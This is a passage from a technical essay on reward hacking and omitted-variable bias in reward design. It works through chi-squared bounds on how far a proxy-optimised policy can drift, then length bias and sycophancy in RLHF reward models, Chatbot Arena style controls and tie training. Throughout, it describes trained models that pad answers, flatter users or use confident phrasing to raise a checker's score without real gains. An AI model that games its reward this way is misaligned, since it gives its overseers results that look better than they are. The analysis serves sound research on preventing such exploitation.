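We measure M and V in standard deviations from their base-policy averages, so both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance equals their correlation ρ. Let m be the gain in average M. Since w reweights the base policy into the trained one, m = E₀[wM] and the drift in V is E₀[wV].

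Now fit a straight line in M to V and another to w:

V = ρM + e

w = 1 + mM + u.

The remainders e and u are uncorrelated with M. The variance of e is 1 − ρ². The variance of w itself is the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = E₀[(w − 1)²],

which, like KL, is zero if the policy hasn't changed. The variance of u is therefore χ² − m². Multiplying the two lines together and averaging gives

drift = ρm + E₀[ue].

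The first term is the forecast from the auxiliary slope. The second is the covariance of two errors, one in predicting V and one in predicting the weights, so the drift differs from ρm by at most

√((1 − ρ²)(χ² − m²)).

Chernozhukov and colleagues consider policies that act on the observed variables, whereas training may also favour patches for reasons unrelated to M. The algebra still holds, because it requires only that both lines are least-squares fits on the same variable. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, have already proved the lower end of the range for the true reward, and their proof also holds for V.

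If the designer discards the four failing patches out of the eight, w is 2 or 0, and χ² and m are both 1. The extra term is then zero because χ² − m² is zero, so V must rise by exactly the forecast 0.5. If the assistant instead learns to repair failing patches without tidying them, m is still 1, but w is 4/3 for tidy passing patches and 4 for untidy ones. χ² is now 1.67, and the drift can lie anywhere from −0.21 to 1.21, a range that includes the actual drift of 0. The designer can therefore detect part of the difference between selection and intervention without scoring V again, because the repairs moved the policy further than the gain in M required.

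### When the sign is certain

If ρ and m are positive, the drift must be positive when ρm is larger than the greatest possible error. Squaring both sides and cancelling terms leaves

m²/χ² + ρ² > 1.

The first term is the squared correlation between w and M. If ρ is negative, the same condition guarantees that V falls.

Positive correlation isn't transitive. X can correlate positively with Y, and Y with Z, while X and Z correlate negatively. A column on the Good Morning America website retells an example that Langford, Schwertman and Owens published in 2001. Among New York Yankees batters, triples correlated positively with base hits, and base hits with home runs, but triples and home runs weren't positively correlated. In *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, Safer and Watson (2008) calculate how strong the first two correlations must be to guarantee a given level of the third. For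 the designer, the three variables are the weights, M and V. If the weights correlate with M as strongly as M correlates with V, both correlations must exceed 0.71 to guarantee that the weights correlate positively with V.

That demanding standard describes the worst case. *When is correlation transitive?* shows that if the variables are generic in a suitable sense, two positive correlations tend to come with a positive third. A designer can then reasonably use ρm as a central forecast. But training may not be generic in this sense, because it selects for whatever raises M.

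The condition does identify some misleading correlations, such as the 0.84 across the four answers to an easy and a hard request. In that example, training doubled the probability of two answers and eliminated the other two, so χ² was 1, but M rose by only 0.24 standard deviations. The two terms, 0.06 and 0.71, sum to 0.77, which is less than 1, so the high correlation did not guarantee that V would rise. V fell by 0.32 standard deviations, exactly the lower end of the range.

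### How quickly the guarantee disappears

Suppose M follows a bell curve and training reweights by exp(tM), which moves the curve up by m standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence is then exp(m²) − 1.

| Gain in M (m) | KL (nats) | χ² | Correlation needed for a certain sign | Possible drift in V if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.09 to 0.41 |
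| 1 | 0.5 | 1.72 | 0.65 | −0.23 to 1.23 |
| 2 | 2 | 53.6 | 0.96 | −5.1 to 7.1 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8,102 | 0.9994 | −76 to 79 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the guarantee ends at a gain of about 0.74 standard deviations, or 0.28 nats. For the guarantee to hold at the 10 nats that OpenAI mentions for summarisation, the correlation would have to exceed 0.99999998.

If M and V are jointly Gaussian, the drift is exactly ρm at every strength, so this pessimism is unwarranted. The range is wide because a correlation is compatible with many other relationships between M and V, some of them much worse. For a gain of 2 and a correlation of 0.5, the V that attains the lower limit looks ordinary across most of the base policy. It is 0.1 at average M and 0.7 at two standard deviations above average, but −4.3 at three and −46 at four. A sample of 100 patches has an 87 per cent chance of containing none with M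 more than three standard deviations above average, so the designer would probably see no sign of the collapse. The true worst case would be milder for a maintainability score with a fixed minimum, because such a score couldn't fall by 46 standard deviations.

The three-behaviour example, with its rare special cases, is also a worst case. With only three behaviours, e and u must be perfectly correlated, so V follows the lower limit throughout training. The guarantee therefore ends at t = 1.4, exactly when V has lost all its gain. This calculation uses the true correlation of 0.43, but in a sample that missed the special cases, the guarantee would appear to last forever.

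The method of selection matters more here than it did for the forecast. Exponential reweighting, best-of-19 sampling and keeping the top 13.5 per cent of answers all use about 2 nats, but they need correlations of 0.96, 0.78 and 0.77 respectively to guarantee the direction. Exponential weights have no upper limit, and here they make a patch four standard deviations above average about 400 times as common, while best-of-19 can't make any patch more than 19 times as common.

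A reward that only records pass or fail is the most favourable case. If training changes the share of patches that pass but not the mix of patches within the passing and failing groups, w takes just two values and is therefore linear in M. Then m² equals χ², and the forecast is exact up to a pass rate of 100 per cent. The repaired patches changed the mix, so they did not meet this condition.

A designer can also shrink the range by replacing the two straight lines with curves that give the average of V and the average of w at each level of M. If training reweights by M alone, the second curve predicts w without error. The remaining problem is to estimate the first curve at levels of M that the base policy seldom reaches.

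### A guarantee for the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues arrived at the same condition from the side of reward hacking, which they define as optimising a proxy and ending with less true reward than the base policy earns. Let r be the correlation between M and the true objective U under the base policy. Their Theorem 5.1 bounds the change in U, in standard deviations, from below:

change in U ≥ (1/r)(m − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

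The right-hand side is positive exactly when m²/χ² + r² exceeds 1. Where the sign is certain, the bound from Liu and colleagues guarantees a somewhat larger improvement than Theorem 5.1 does. For a Gaussian M with a gain of 1 and r = 0.9, U must rise by at least 0.53 under their bound and by at least 0.48 under Theorem 5.1.

A guarantee for U does not imply one for V, as with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. With γ = 1, equal variances and ρ = 0.5, the correlation between M and U is 0.87. Under Gaussian reweighting, the sign of the change in U is then guaranteed up to a gain of about 1.5 standard deviations, twice the limit for V.

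Theorem 5.1 also suggests what to optimise. After dropping constants, the right-hand side becomes

average M − λ√χ², with λ = σ_M√(1 − r²).

The weaker the correlation, the larger the penalty for leaving the base policy. The base policy itself has no gain and no penalty, so a policy that maximises this objective can't have a lower true reward than the base policy.

It may not have a higher one either. If training could reweight all behaviour freely, a small step with w = 1 + mM would always help, since χ² would equal m². But training can't change the requests the assistant receives or the traffic a self-driving car meets. Laidlaw and colleagues show that improvement is hard to guarantee in general.

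### Chi-squared and KL penalties

Most developers who penalise distance from a base model use KL. KL is the average of log w over the new policy's behaviour, while χ² is the average of w, minus 1. Suppose the base policy produces some text once in a billion tries and the trained policy produces it once in a hundred. This adds only about 0.15 nats to the KL but about 100,000 to χ². The two heavy-tailed policies that had KLs of 0.08 and 0.00015 nats would both have a χ² of about 100, so under a χ² penalty, making the error rarer and more extreme would no longer reduce the penalty.

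Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in the five environments where unpenalised training had failed. They tested two versions of each penalty. One compares the actions that the two policies take in a given situation, as is usual for chatbots. The other compares how often the policies reach each combination of situation and action, as Theorem 5.1 requires. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty strength for each version.

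| Environment | Base policy | KL on actions | KL on situations and actions | χ² on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

The χ² penalty did best in every row, but its lead over KL on the same quantity is small except in the tomato grid. For the chatbot, the lead is 0.13, and the KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs. The two KL versions are identical for the chatbot because each answer is a single action. Another KL variant, which compared only situations, beat all of these in the pandemic simulation with a result of −10.24.

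The choice of what the penalty compares made a bigger difference, most clearly for blood glucose. The proxy reward is lower when more insulin is used, so the trained policy gives slightly less at each step. Each action looks almost normal, but the shortfalls accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty that compares only actions can guarantee a limit on the loss of true reward.

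These results are better evidence for the penalty than for the guarantee. For any correlation up to 0.9, the formula sets λ to at least 0.44σ_M. Laidlaw and colleagues tried values of λ down to 0.01σ_M, and down to 0.0001σ_M for the chatbot. If a run improves with a much weaker penalty than the formula requires, the theorem doesn't explain the improvement.

Liu and colleagues tested the guarantee more directly. They trained policies to maximise their own lower bound, which depends on an assumed correlation r, and reported the bound each policy reached. The table shows the setting they selected in four environments and the worst case, measured in standard deviations relative to the base policy.

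| Environment | Assumed r | Worst case | True reward, base policy | True reward, trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato grid | 0.4 | −1.37 | 5.96 | 8.24 |
| Traffic | 0.3 | −268 | −1,004 | −750 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −63 | −12.01 | −11.01 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | 0.9 | −1.71 | −79.7 | −48.2 |

The true reward improved every time, yet the worst case was always negative, as it was at every other value of r tested in these environments. The guarantee therefore covered none of the improvements. Training was meant to raise the worst case, but it did worse than leaving the policy unchanged, which gives a worst case of exactly zero. One likely cause is the second neural network that estimates w, which the method needs for every situation and action. Liu and colleagues found that earlier experiments had trained this network too little. Training could also do badly on the true reward,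 which fell to about 1 or lower for the tomato robot when the assumed correlation was 0.1, or 0.7 or more.

### Long texts and new behaviour

For a language model, χ² grows exponentially with the length of the answer. Suppose training shifts the probabilities of each token (a word or part of a word) independently, with a χ² of 0.01 per token, and as efficiently as possible, so that M gains 0.1 standard deviations of its per-token score. The total gain in M is the sum of the per-token gains, but 1 + χ² for the whole answer is the product of the per-token values.

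| Tokens | Gain in M (standard deviations) | χ² | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 20,958 | 0.9998 |

A patch can run to a thousand tokens. Much of this divergence may be harmless, such as more frequent use of certain variable names, but it still widens the range. If the designer knew that maintainability depended on only a few properties of a patch, it would be enough to compare how often each combination of those properties and M occurred before and after training. The χ² computed from these frequencies is never larger than the one for whole texts and could be far smaller. However, the designer's list could omit a property that affects maintainability.

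The guarantee doesn't hold if the trained policy does anything that the base policy never does. In that case w is infinite, and the correlation puts no limit on how bad the new behaviour is, because it was measured only on the base policy's behaviour. Language models usually give every text some positive probability, so the theorem formally applies to them. But a text that the base model would produce once in 10³⁰ attempts is effectively new, and χ² would be enormous if training made it common.

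### Judging how bad the omitted variable could be

Economists also face a worst case that is often too pessimistic to be useful but that the data can't rule out. They usually respond with sensitivity analysis, in which they calculate how strong an omitted variable would have to be to overturn a result, then argue about whether such a variable is plausible.

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, illustrate this with a survey from Darfur. People who were injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher on an index of support for peace, which runs from 0 to 1, than others from the same village with similar characteristics. A critic might object that people in the village centre were both more exposed and different in their attitudes. Cinelli and Hazlett summarise how strong such a confounder must be in a robustness value,

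RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²),

where f is the estimate's t-statistic divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom. In this case RV is 13.9 per cent. To reduce the estimate to zero, a confounder that was equally related to injury and to attitudes would have to explain 13.9 per cent of the remaining variation in each.

Gender, which was measured, gives a benchmark for how strong an unmeasured confounder could plausibly be. The attackers singled out women for sexual violence, so gender was arguably the strongest visible predictor of who was harmed within a village. A confounder as strong as gender would explain at most 12 per cent of the remaining variation in attitudes and 1 per cent in injury, too little to remove the estimated effect of injury on attitudes. Even a confounder three times as strong would leave 32 per cent of the estimate.

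Judging an omitted variable's strength by comparing it with a measured one can mislead. In a simulation with no true effect, Cinelli and Hazlett made the omitted variable exactly as strong as a measured one. After adjusting for the omitted variable, the naive comparison still gave an effect of 0.31, while their corrected version gave zero. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) warns that older methods can also mislead when the omitted variable is correlated with the measured controls.

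A reward designer could do something similar. Let κ be the correlation between the two remainders, e and u. Then

drift = ρm + κ√((1 − ρ²)(χ² − m²)).

The range derived above allows κ to be anything from −1 to 1. Economists often make the equivalent assumption. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025), an example based on the travel site Booking.com, notes that analysts typically set the correlation of the errors to its maximum of 1. The designer can instead calculate the κ that would cancel the forecast. With ρ = 0.5 and Gaussian reweighting, it is −0.68 for a gain of 1 standard deviation, −0.16 for a gain of 2 and −0.02 for a gain of 3. A reversal after a gain of 1 would therefore require a close alignment between what training favours and what harms maintainability, while after a gain of 3 a barely detectable alignment would be enough.

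In place of gender, the designer could use properties of a patch that a computer can score before and after training, such as length, speed or the share of copied code. Each property has its own ρ and drift, from which the designer can calculate its κ. If no property has a κ below −0.05, a reversal that requires a κ of −0.16 looks less likely. Cinelli and Hazlett caution that weak comparison variables make any result look robust, so the designer needs good reason to think the list includes the properties training affects most. They also decline to set a universal threshold above which a robustness value is reassuring.

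The correlation ρ must also be estimated. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose theirs. They suggest estimating it from labelled samples and using the lower end of the confidence interval. If reviewers scored 100 patches and found a correlation of 0.5, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.63. Using 0.34 would reduce the gain for which the sign is guaranteed from 0.74 to about 0.49 standard deviations.

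The training run itself can also provide evidence. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (Bach, Klaassen and colleagues, 2025) studies comparisons of how two groups change over time, and uses the gap between the groups' trends before a treatment to judge how large the bias might be afterwards. Similarly, a designer could have reviewers score patches from several early versions of the assistant, calculate κ for maintainability at each, and assume the worst value for later versions. Bach and colleagues point out that similar trends before a treatment don't guarantee similar trends after it. The risk is greater for the designer because training keeps searching for new ways to raise M, whereas the victims in Darfur weren't selected to bias an estimate. A κ measured before training finds a new way to raise M doesn't reflect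 the effect of that change.

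## What if the reward was itself learned from data that left something out?

In the earlier examples, the designer wrote the reward and knew that it left out maintainability. Chatbot developers often can't write down what makes an answer good, so they ask people to compare answers, fit a reward to those choices and train the chatbot on it. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters care about something that the fitted reward can't detect, omitted-variable bias is a literal error in the reward's coefficients rather than an analogy, and training rewards the chatbot according to those coefficients.

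### The Bradley–Terry model

A rater reads a question and two answers, A and B, and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every answer has a reward r, and that

P(rater picks A) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73 per cent of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88 per cent. Developers usually train a neural network to calculate r by minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). If r is a weighted sum of features, this is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features.

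Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a question does not change any of these probabilities. Comparing answers to the same question therefore removes any constant difference between easy and hard questions, much as the fixed-effects regression did for requests.

### How length gets credit for accuracy

Suppose the raters' reward is

r = 1.0 × accuracy − 0.2 × length,

and accuracy rises by 0.4 per unit of length, because fuller answers tend to contain more correct detail. By the linear bias formula, a reward model with access only to length learns a weight of −0.2 + 1.0 × 0.4 = +0.2.

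If two equally accurate answers differ by one unit of length, raters pick the longer one only 45 per cent of the time. In the dataset, they pick it about 54 per cent of the time because the longer answer is usually more accurate. The regression is logistic, so differences in accuracy that are unrelated to length shrink the fitted weight to slightly below 0.2 by making the raters' choices look noisier. If those differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the weight is about 0.17, which still has the wrong sign.

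Padding an answer by one unit now raises the learned reward by about 0.2 but lowers the raters' reward by 0.2, so the chatbot is rewarded for doing what raters dislike. If training only made existing longer answers more common, accuracy would rise with length and the raters' reward would go up by 0.2. The learned weight therefore predicts the effect of selecting existing longer answers well, but it has the wrong sign for padding, which a language model can easily produce.

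Real reward models read the whole answer, so they have some evidence about accuracy. Suppose a reward model also has a noisy accuracy signal, and λ is the share of that signal's variance, among answers of equal length, that reflects real differences in accuracy. In a linear regression, the weight on the signal is λ and the weight on length is

−0.2 + 0.4(1 − λ).

With no information about accuracy, λ is 0 and the length weight is +0.2. The weight falls to zero when half of the variance is real, and reaches the correct −0.2 only when the signal is perfect. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a similar case, in which a hidden variable drives both quality and length and the reward model has only a noisy measure of quality. Length has no effect on preferences in the simulation, but the standard reward model still gives it a positive weight.

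### Length in early RLHF

RLHF was already known to make answers longer when Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked, in *A Long Way to Go*, how much of the improvement in reward came from length alone. They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets: questions with human ratings (WebGPT), technical questions with upvotes (Stack) and conversations with synthetic preferences (RLCD). To separate the effect of length from other effects, they grouped answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bin.

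| Dataset | How often the preferred answer is longer | Correlation of learned reward with length | Share of reward gain due to length | Average tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 98% | 100, 230 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 47% | 203, 257 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 73% | 59, 94 |

They also replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, AI models standing in for human raters preferred the resulting answers to those of the original model 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for answers produced using the learned reward. On Stack and RLCD, the length reward did slightly better than the learned one. However, the AI raters may favour long answers, and some of the extra length may have been useful.

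The WebGPT raters slightly preferred longer answers, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Accuracy, the omitted variable, could explain the raters' preference, but probably not all of the increase. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models still had low confidence in their predictions for most training comparisons. Their confident predictions, including wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. Length is easy to detect, so a reward model can learn to depend on it before it has learned much about accuracy.

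### Style control in Chatbot Arena

On LMSYS's website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The site ranks chatbots using a Bradley–Terry regression with one coefficient per chatbot. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) added four style features to the regression: the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. Each chatbot's coefficient then estimates how often it would win if both answers had the same style.

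| Features added | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting only | not included | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | not included | not included | not included |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

The coefficient on lists shows omitted-variable bias in real preference data. It falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length, so most of the apparent preference for lists was due to length.

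Adding all four controls also changed the rankings. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The new ranking doesn't necessarily measure substance alone. As LMSYS acknowledges, length may be correlated with quality that the regression doesn't measure. For example, a step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Some of the 0.249 may therefore reflect good explanations, and controlling for length would deny chatbots credit for them. In the worked example, a length coefficient of +0.2 would look like a preference for long answers even though raters dislike them. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added controls for emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, and these controls can have the same problem.

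### Raters and reward models on the same pairs

Testing whether people like a feature for its own sake requires changing that feature and leaving the rest of the answer alone. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this with a language model, which rewrote answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more sycophantic or vaguer. People judged 100 pairs of answers for each feature, and reward models scored the same pairs.

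Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The signs match those in the worked example, where raters give length a weight of −0.2 and the fitted reward gives it +0.2.

However, if a feature gets credit for unseen quality, as the omitted-variable explanation holds, human choices should favour it more in ordinary training data, where quality varies with it, than in the rewritten pairs. This was true of jargon. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one answer contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4 per cent of the time, but they liked jargon less when it was added on its own. Length, vagueness and sycophancy correlated with human choices about equally in both kinds of data, and list formatting was more popular in the rewritten pairs. The omitted-variable explanation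 therefore fits jargon better than the other features. The reward models seem to have exaggerated those for some other reason, perhaps the one that Singhal and colleagues found for length.

### The causal account of preference learning

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, regard a pair of answers as a treatment and the rater's choice as its outcome. The reward model must then predict what raters would have chosen if they had seen different answers. This requires that no unmeasured trait of the rater affects both which answers they see and which they prefer, and that the data cover every relevant combination of features.

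Ordinary data collection can violate both requirements. Medical experts ask more technical questions than other users and may also prefer more technical answers. If the dataset doesn't record expertise, a reward model can learn to favour jargon for everyone who asks a technical question. Comparing answers to the same question doesn't fix this, because expertise changes how much a rater values jargon rather than adding the same amount to both answers' rewards.

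Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also warn that failing to measure every factor that influences rewards "will necessarily lead to omitted-variable bias". This is too strong for linear regression, where omitting a factor uncorrelated with the included ones causes no bias. It is closer to the truth for a Bradley–Terry model, where omitting even a factor unrelated to the included ones shrinks their weights, as in the worked example.

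Their first experiment shows that correlated features can make reward models generalise worse even when nothing is missing from the text. They used real answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, generated preferences that weighted truthfulness at ¼ and instruction-following at ¾, and varied the correlation between the scores in the training data. When the scores were uncorrelated in training, reward models correctly predicted 69.3 per cent of choices on similar data and 64.5 per cent on data where the correlation was negative. With a training correlation of 0.9, these figures fell to 67.6 and 57.8 per cent, so a test on similar data would hardly have revealed the problem.

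Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, derive a formula for the weight on a feature that raters don't care about. They study direct preference optimisation, which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the chatbot itself without a separate reward model. With accuracy as the only feature that matters and length as the only one that doesn't, their result simplifies to

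weight on length ∝ d_L − b·d_A,

where d_L and d_A are the winner's average leads in length and accuracy, and b is the slope for predicting a difference in length from a difference in accuracy. The weight is therefore proportional to the part of the winner's lead in length that its lead in accuracy doesn't explain. None of these quantities depends on the number of comparisons, so collecting more of the same data doesn't help.

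Moya and colleagues conclude that the weight on length is generally not zero. But if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, care only about accuracy and see only small differences in reward, the winner's lead in length is exactly what its lead in accuracy predicts, so the two terms cancel. If the reward model leaves out accuracy, there is no second term to subtract, and the weight reflects the whole lead in length.

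The cancellation is not reliable in practice. A post about this work, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, describes a test in which a small Llama model chose between two hotels. Price, location, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better, and the prompt listed them all. It also listed irrelevant facts, such as the street number, which had a correlation of 0.99 with the hotel's true value in training. The model chose correctly 92 per cent of the time on data similar to its training data, but only 64 per cent when the researchers reversed the correlation.

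### Correcting the weight on length

A designer who discovers that raters dislike length can subtract a length penalty from the reward. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.4 per unit changes the learned weight on length from +0.2 to −0.2, which matches the raters' weight. But the reward still omits accuracy. The table shows how the raters' reward changes when training moves length by one unit in whichever direction raises the training reward.

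| Weight on length | Direction of change | If training selects existing answers | If training only adds or removes padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 (fitted) | Longer | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| −0.2 (corrected) | Shorter | −0.2 | +0.2 |

The corrected weight stops the chatbot from padding its answers. But under selection it gives a worse result than the biased weight, because shorter answers are less accurate and nothing in the reward makes up for that.

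Attempts to remove length bias have had a similar problem. Singhal and colleagues balanced their training data so that the preferred answer was as likely to be shorter as longer. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model then predicted only 52.6 per cent of human choices, barely better than a coin toss. On Stack, balancing also made the reward model less accurate, but the chatbot trained with it wrote shorter answers. The AI raters preferred these to answers from standard training 57 per cent of the time. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation between reward and length.

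A newer method reached much the same limit with a larger reward model. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimated how each training comparison affected a 9-billion-parameter reward model's reliance on style, then reweighted the comparisons and retrained the model. The table shows how often each version preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one.

| Which answer has the longer or richer style | Before | After |
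|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Neither | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Incorrect answer | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The gain of 14.2 points where style was misleading almost exactly offset the loss of 14.0 points where it was helpful. The new weights had removed undeserved credit for style, but the reward model was no better than before at recognising a correct answer when the styles matched.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides causal methods into those that try to weaken the influence of irrelevant features and those that try to strengthen the influence of relevant ones. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) takes the second approach. Its method, Crome, trains a reward model on answers that differ in qualities such as accuracy. An AI judge preferred the answers Crome picked from a set of candidates to those picked by a standard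 reward model, however many candidates there were.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates relevant from irrelevant features inside the reward model. On preferred answers to maths problems, its average reward barely changed with length. This is a sensible test if all the preferred answers are correct. In general, though, average reward should change with length if average quality does. In the worked example, a perfect reward model's average score would rise by 0.2 per unit of length, because longer answers are better on average.

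In *tie training*, the designer adds pairs of equally good answers and chooses the winner of each pair at random. Any feature that differs within these pairs then stops predicting the winner, so its weight shrinks without the designer having to list it as irrelevant. In the hotel test, adding 30 per cent ties with large differences in irrelevant features raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from 64 to 87 per cent, with no loss on similar data. Someone must still judge when two answers are equally good, which is hard if nobody could measure the answers' accuracy.

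### Two omissions that offset each other

Kevin Clarke pointed out in 2005 that controlling for one omitted variable can make a biased estimate worse if others are still missing. In *Omitted Variables, Countervailing Effects, and the Possibility of Overadjustment* (2018), Clarke, Kenkel and Rueda show how this happens when two omitted variables bias the estimate in opposite directions.

Suppose a reward model has access only to formatting, and raters also care about accuracy, with a weight of 1, and vagueness, with a weight of −1. All three features have a variance of 1. Formatting has a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy and 0.4 with vagueness. In a linear regression, the weight on formatting then has a bias of +0.5 from accuracy and −0.4 from vagueness, for a total of +0.1. If the designer adds a perfect measure of accuracy, the +0.5 disappears. What remains depends on the correlation between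 accuracy and vagueness, r:

remaining bias = −(0.4 − 0.5r)/(1 − 0.5²).

| Correlation between accuracy and vagueness | Bias before adding accuracy | Bias after adding accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.80 |
| 0 | +0.1 | −0.53 |
| 0.2 | +0.1 | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | −0.20 |
| 0.8 | +0.1 | 0 |

The remaining bias is −0.4 or worse if the correlation is 0.2 or less. Adding the accuracy measure helps only if the correlation is above 0.65, because it then also captures much of the vagueness. The designer therefore can't tell whether a control will help without knowing something about the variables that are still missing.

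In the Chatbot Arena rankings, for example, controlling for length alone moved one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 10th to 8th, and controlling for formatting alone moved it to 13th. With both controls it was 10th again. If the ranking with both controls is the best one, the uncontrolled ranking placed this chatbot correctly, and adding either control alone made its placement less accurate.

The same thing can happen when a designer adds a missing objective to a reward. Suppose the coding assistant's designer cares equally about tests passed, maintainability and running speed. All three are Gaussian with a variance of 1. The correlation is 0.5 between tests passed and maintainability, −0.4 between tests passed and speed, and −0.8 between maintainability and speed. The table shows the results of applying the covariance rule after 0.5 nats of optimisation.

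| Reward | Change in tests passed | Change in maintainability | Change in speed | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | +1.00 | +0.50 | −0.40 | +1.10 |
| Tests and maintainability | +0.87 | +0.87 | −0.69 | +1.04 |
| All three | +0.87 | +0.55 | −0.16 | +1.26 |

Adding maintainability to the reward raises maintainability, as intended, but speed falls much further, and the total gain is slightly smaller than if the designer had left the reward alone. The total gain shrinks only when the two omitted objectives conflict strongly. If their correlation were weaker than about −0.7, adding maintainability would increase the total gain, although speed would still fall faster than before if the correlation was below about −0.29.

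Corrections can also overshoot. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the answer with more of an unwanted feature was always the rejected one. The reward models' disagreement with human majorities fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy. The reward models had already favoured sycophantic answers less often than people did, so training them against sycophancy moved them further from human choices.

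*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a tie can increase a model's overall reliance on irrelevant features if it is badly chosen. A tie penalises only the combined effect of all the features that differ between its two answers, so removing that effect can push an individual weight further from zero. The paper proposes estimating each tie's effect before training and using only the most helpful ties.

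### When training optimises the added measure

A control variable in a regression only has to describe existing answers, but once it becomes part of a reward, training also gives the chatbot an incentive to change it.

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) builds a reward from explicit criteria. The researchers turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, had language models score answers on the 89 most relevant ones, and fitted a weight for each of these to AI rankings of the answers. With Gemma's rankings, the weight on sycophancy came out positive, although the constitution discourages it. A neural reward model could have hidden this error, but here the designers could see the weight and change it. Increasing the penalty on sycophancy made the trained models' ratings of a text depend much less on whether the user claimed to like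 it, even for types of text absent from the training data.

Some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained, which Gaebler and colleagues attribute partly to grading errors. A large penalty can favour the more sycophantic of two answers if the grader mistakenly gives it a lower sycophancy score. They also warn that training pressure could shift to behaviours missing from the criteria. Their method picks the best answers from a fixed set and trains the model to imitate them, which is close to pure selection. They leave open whether the result would hold under reinforcement learning, where the model can search for new answers that exploit the grader.

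*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) examines a length correction under that kind of training. The reward came from a model's own estimate of whether an answer was correct, and this estimate had a length bias. The researchers varied how strongly they corrected for it. When the reward was continuous, the strength of the correction determined whether answers grew or shrank, because length followed whatever dependence on it remained in the reward. Even a small remaining dependence can keep changing answer length during training, though it would hardly affect a ranking of existing answers.

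Adding a measure of accuracy has the same weakness. Suppose that, among answers of equal length, 75 per cent of the variance in an accuracy checker's scores reflects real differences in accuracy. The fitted reward in the worked example then gives those scores a weight of 0.75 and length a weight of −0.1, so padding no longer raises the reward. If the chatbot finds a confident phrasing that raises the checker's score by one unit without making the answer more accurate, its reward rises by 0.75 and the raters gain nothing. If some answers use this phrasing and others don't, the checker's scores become less informative about accuracy. Once the share of variance that reflects accuracy has fallen to 30 per cent, a reward fitted to new comparisons gives length a weight of +0.08, and padding raises the reward again.
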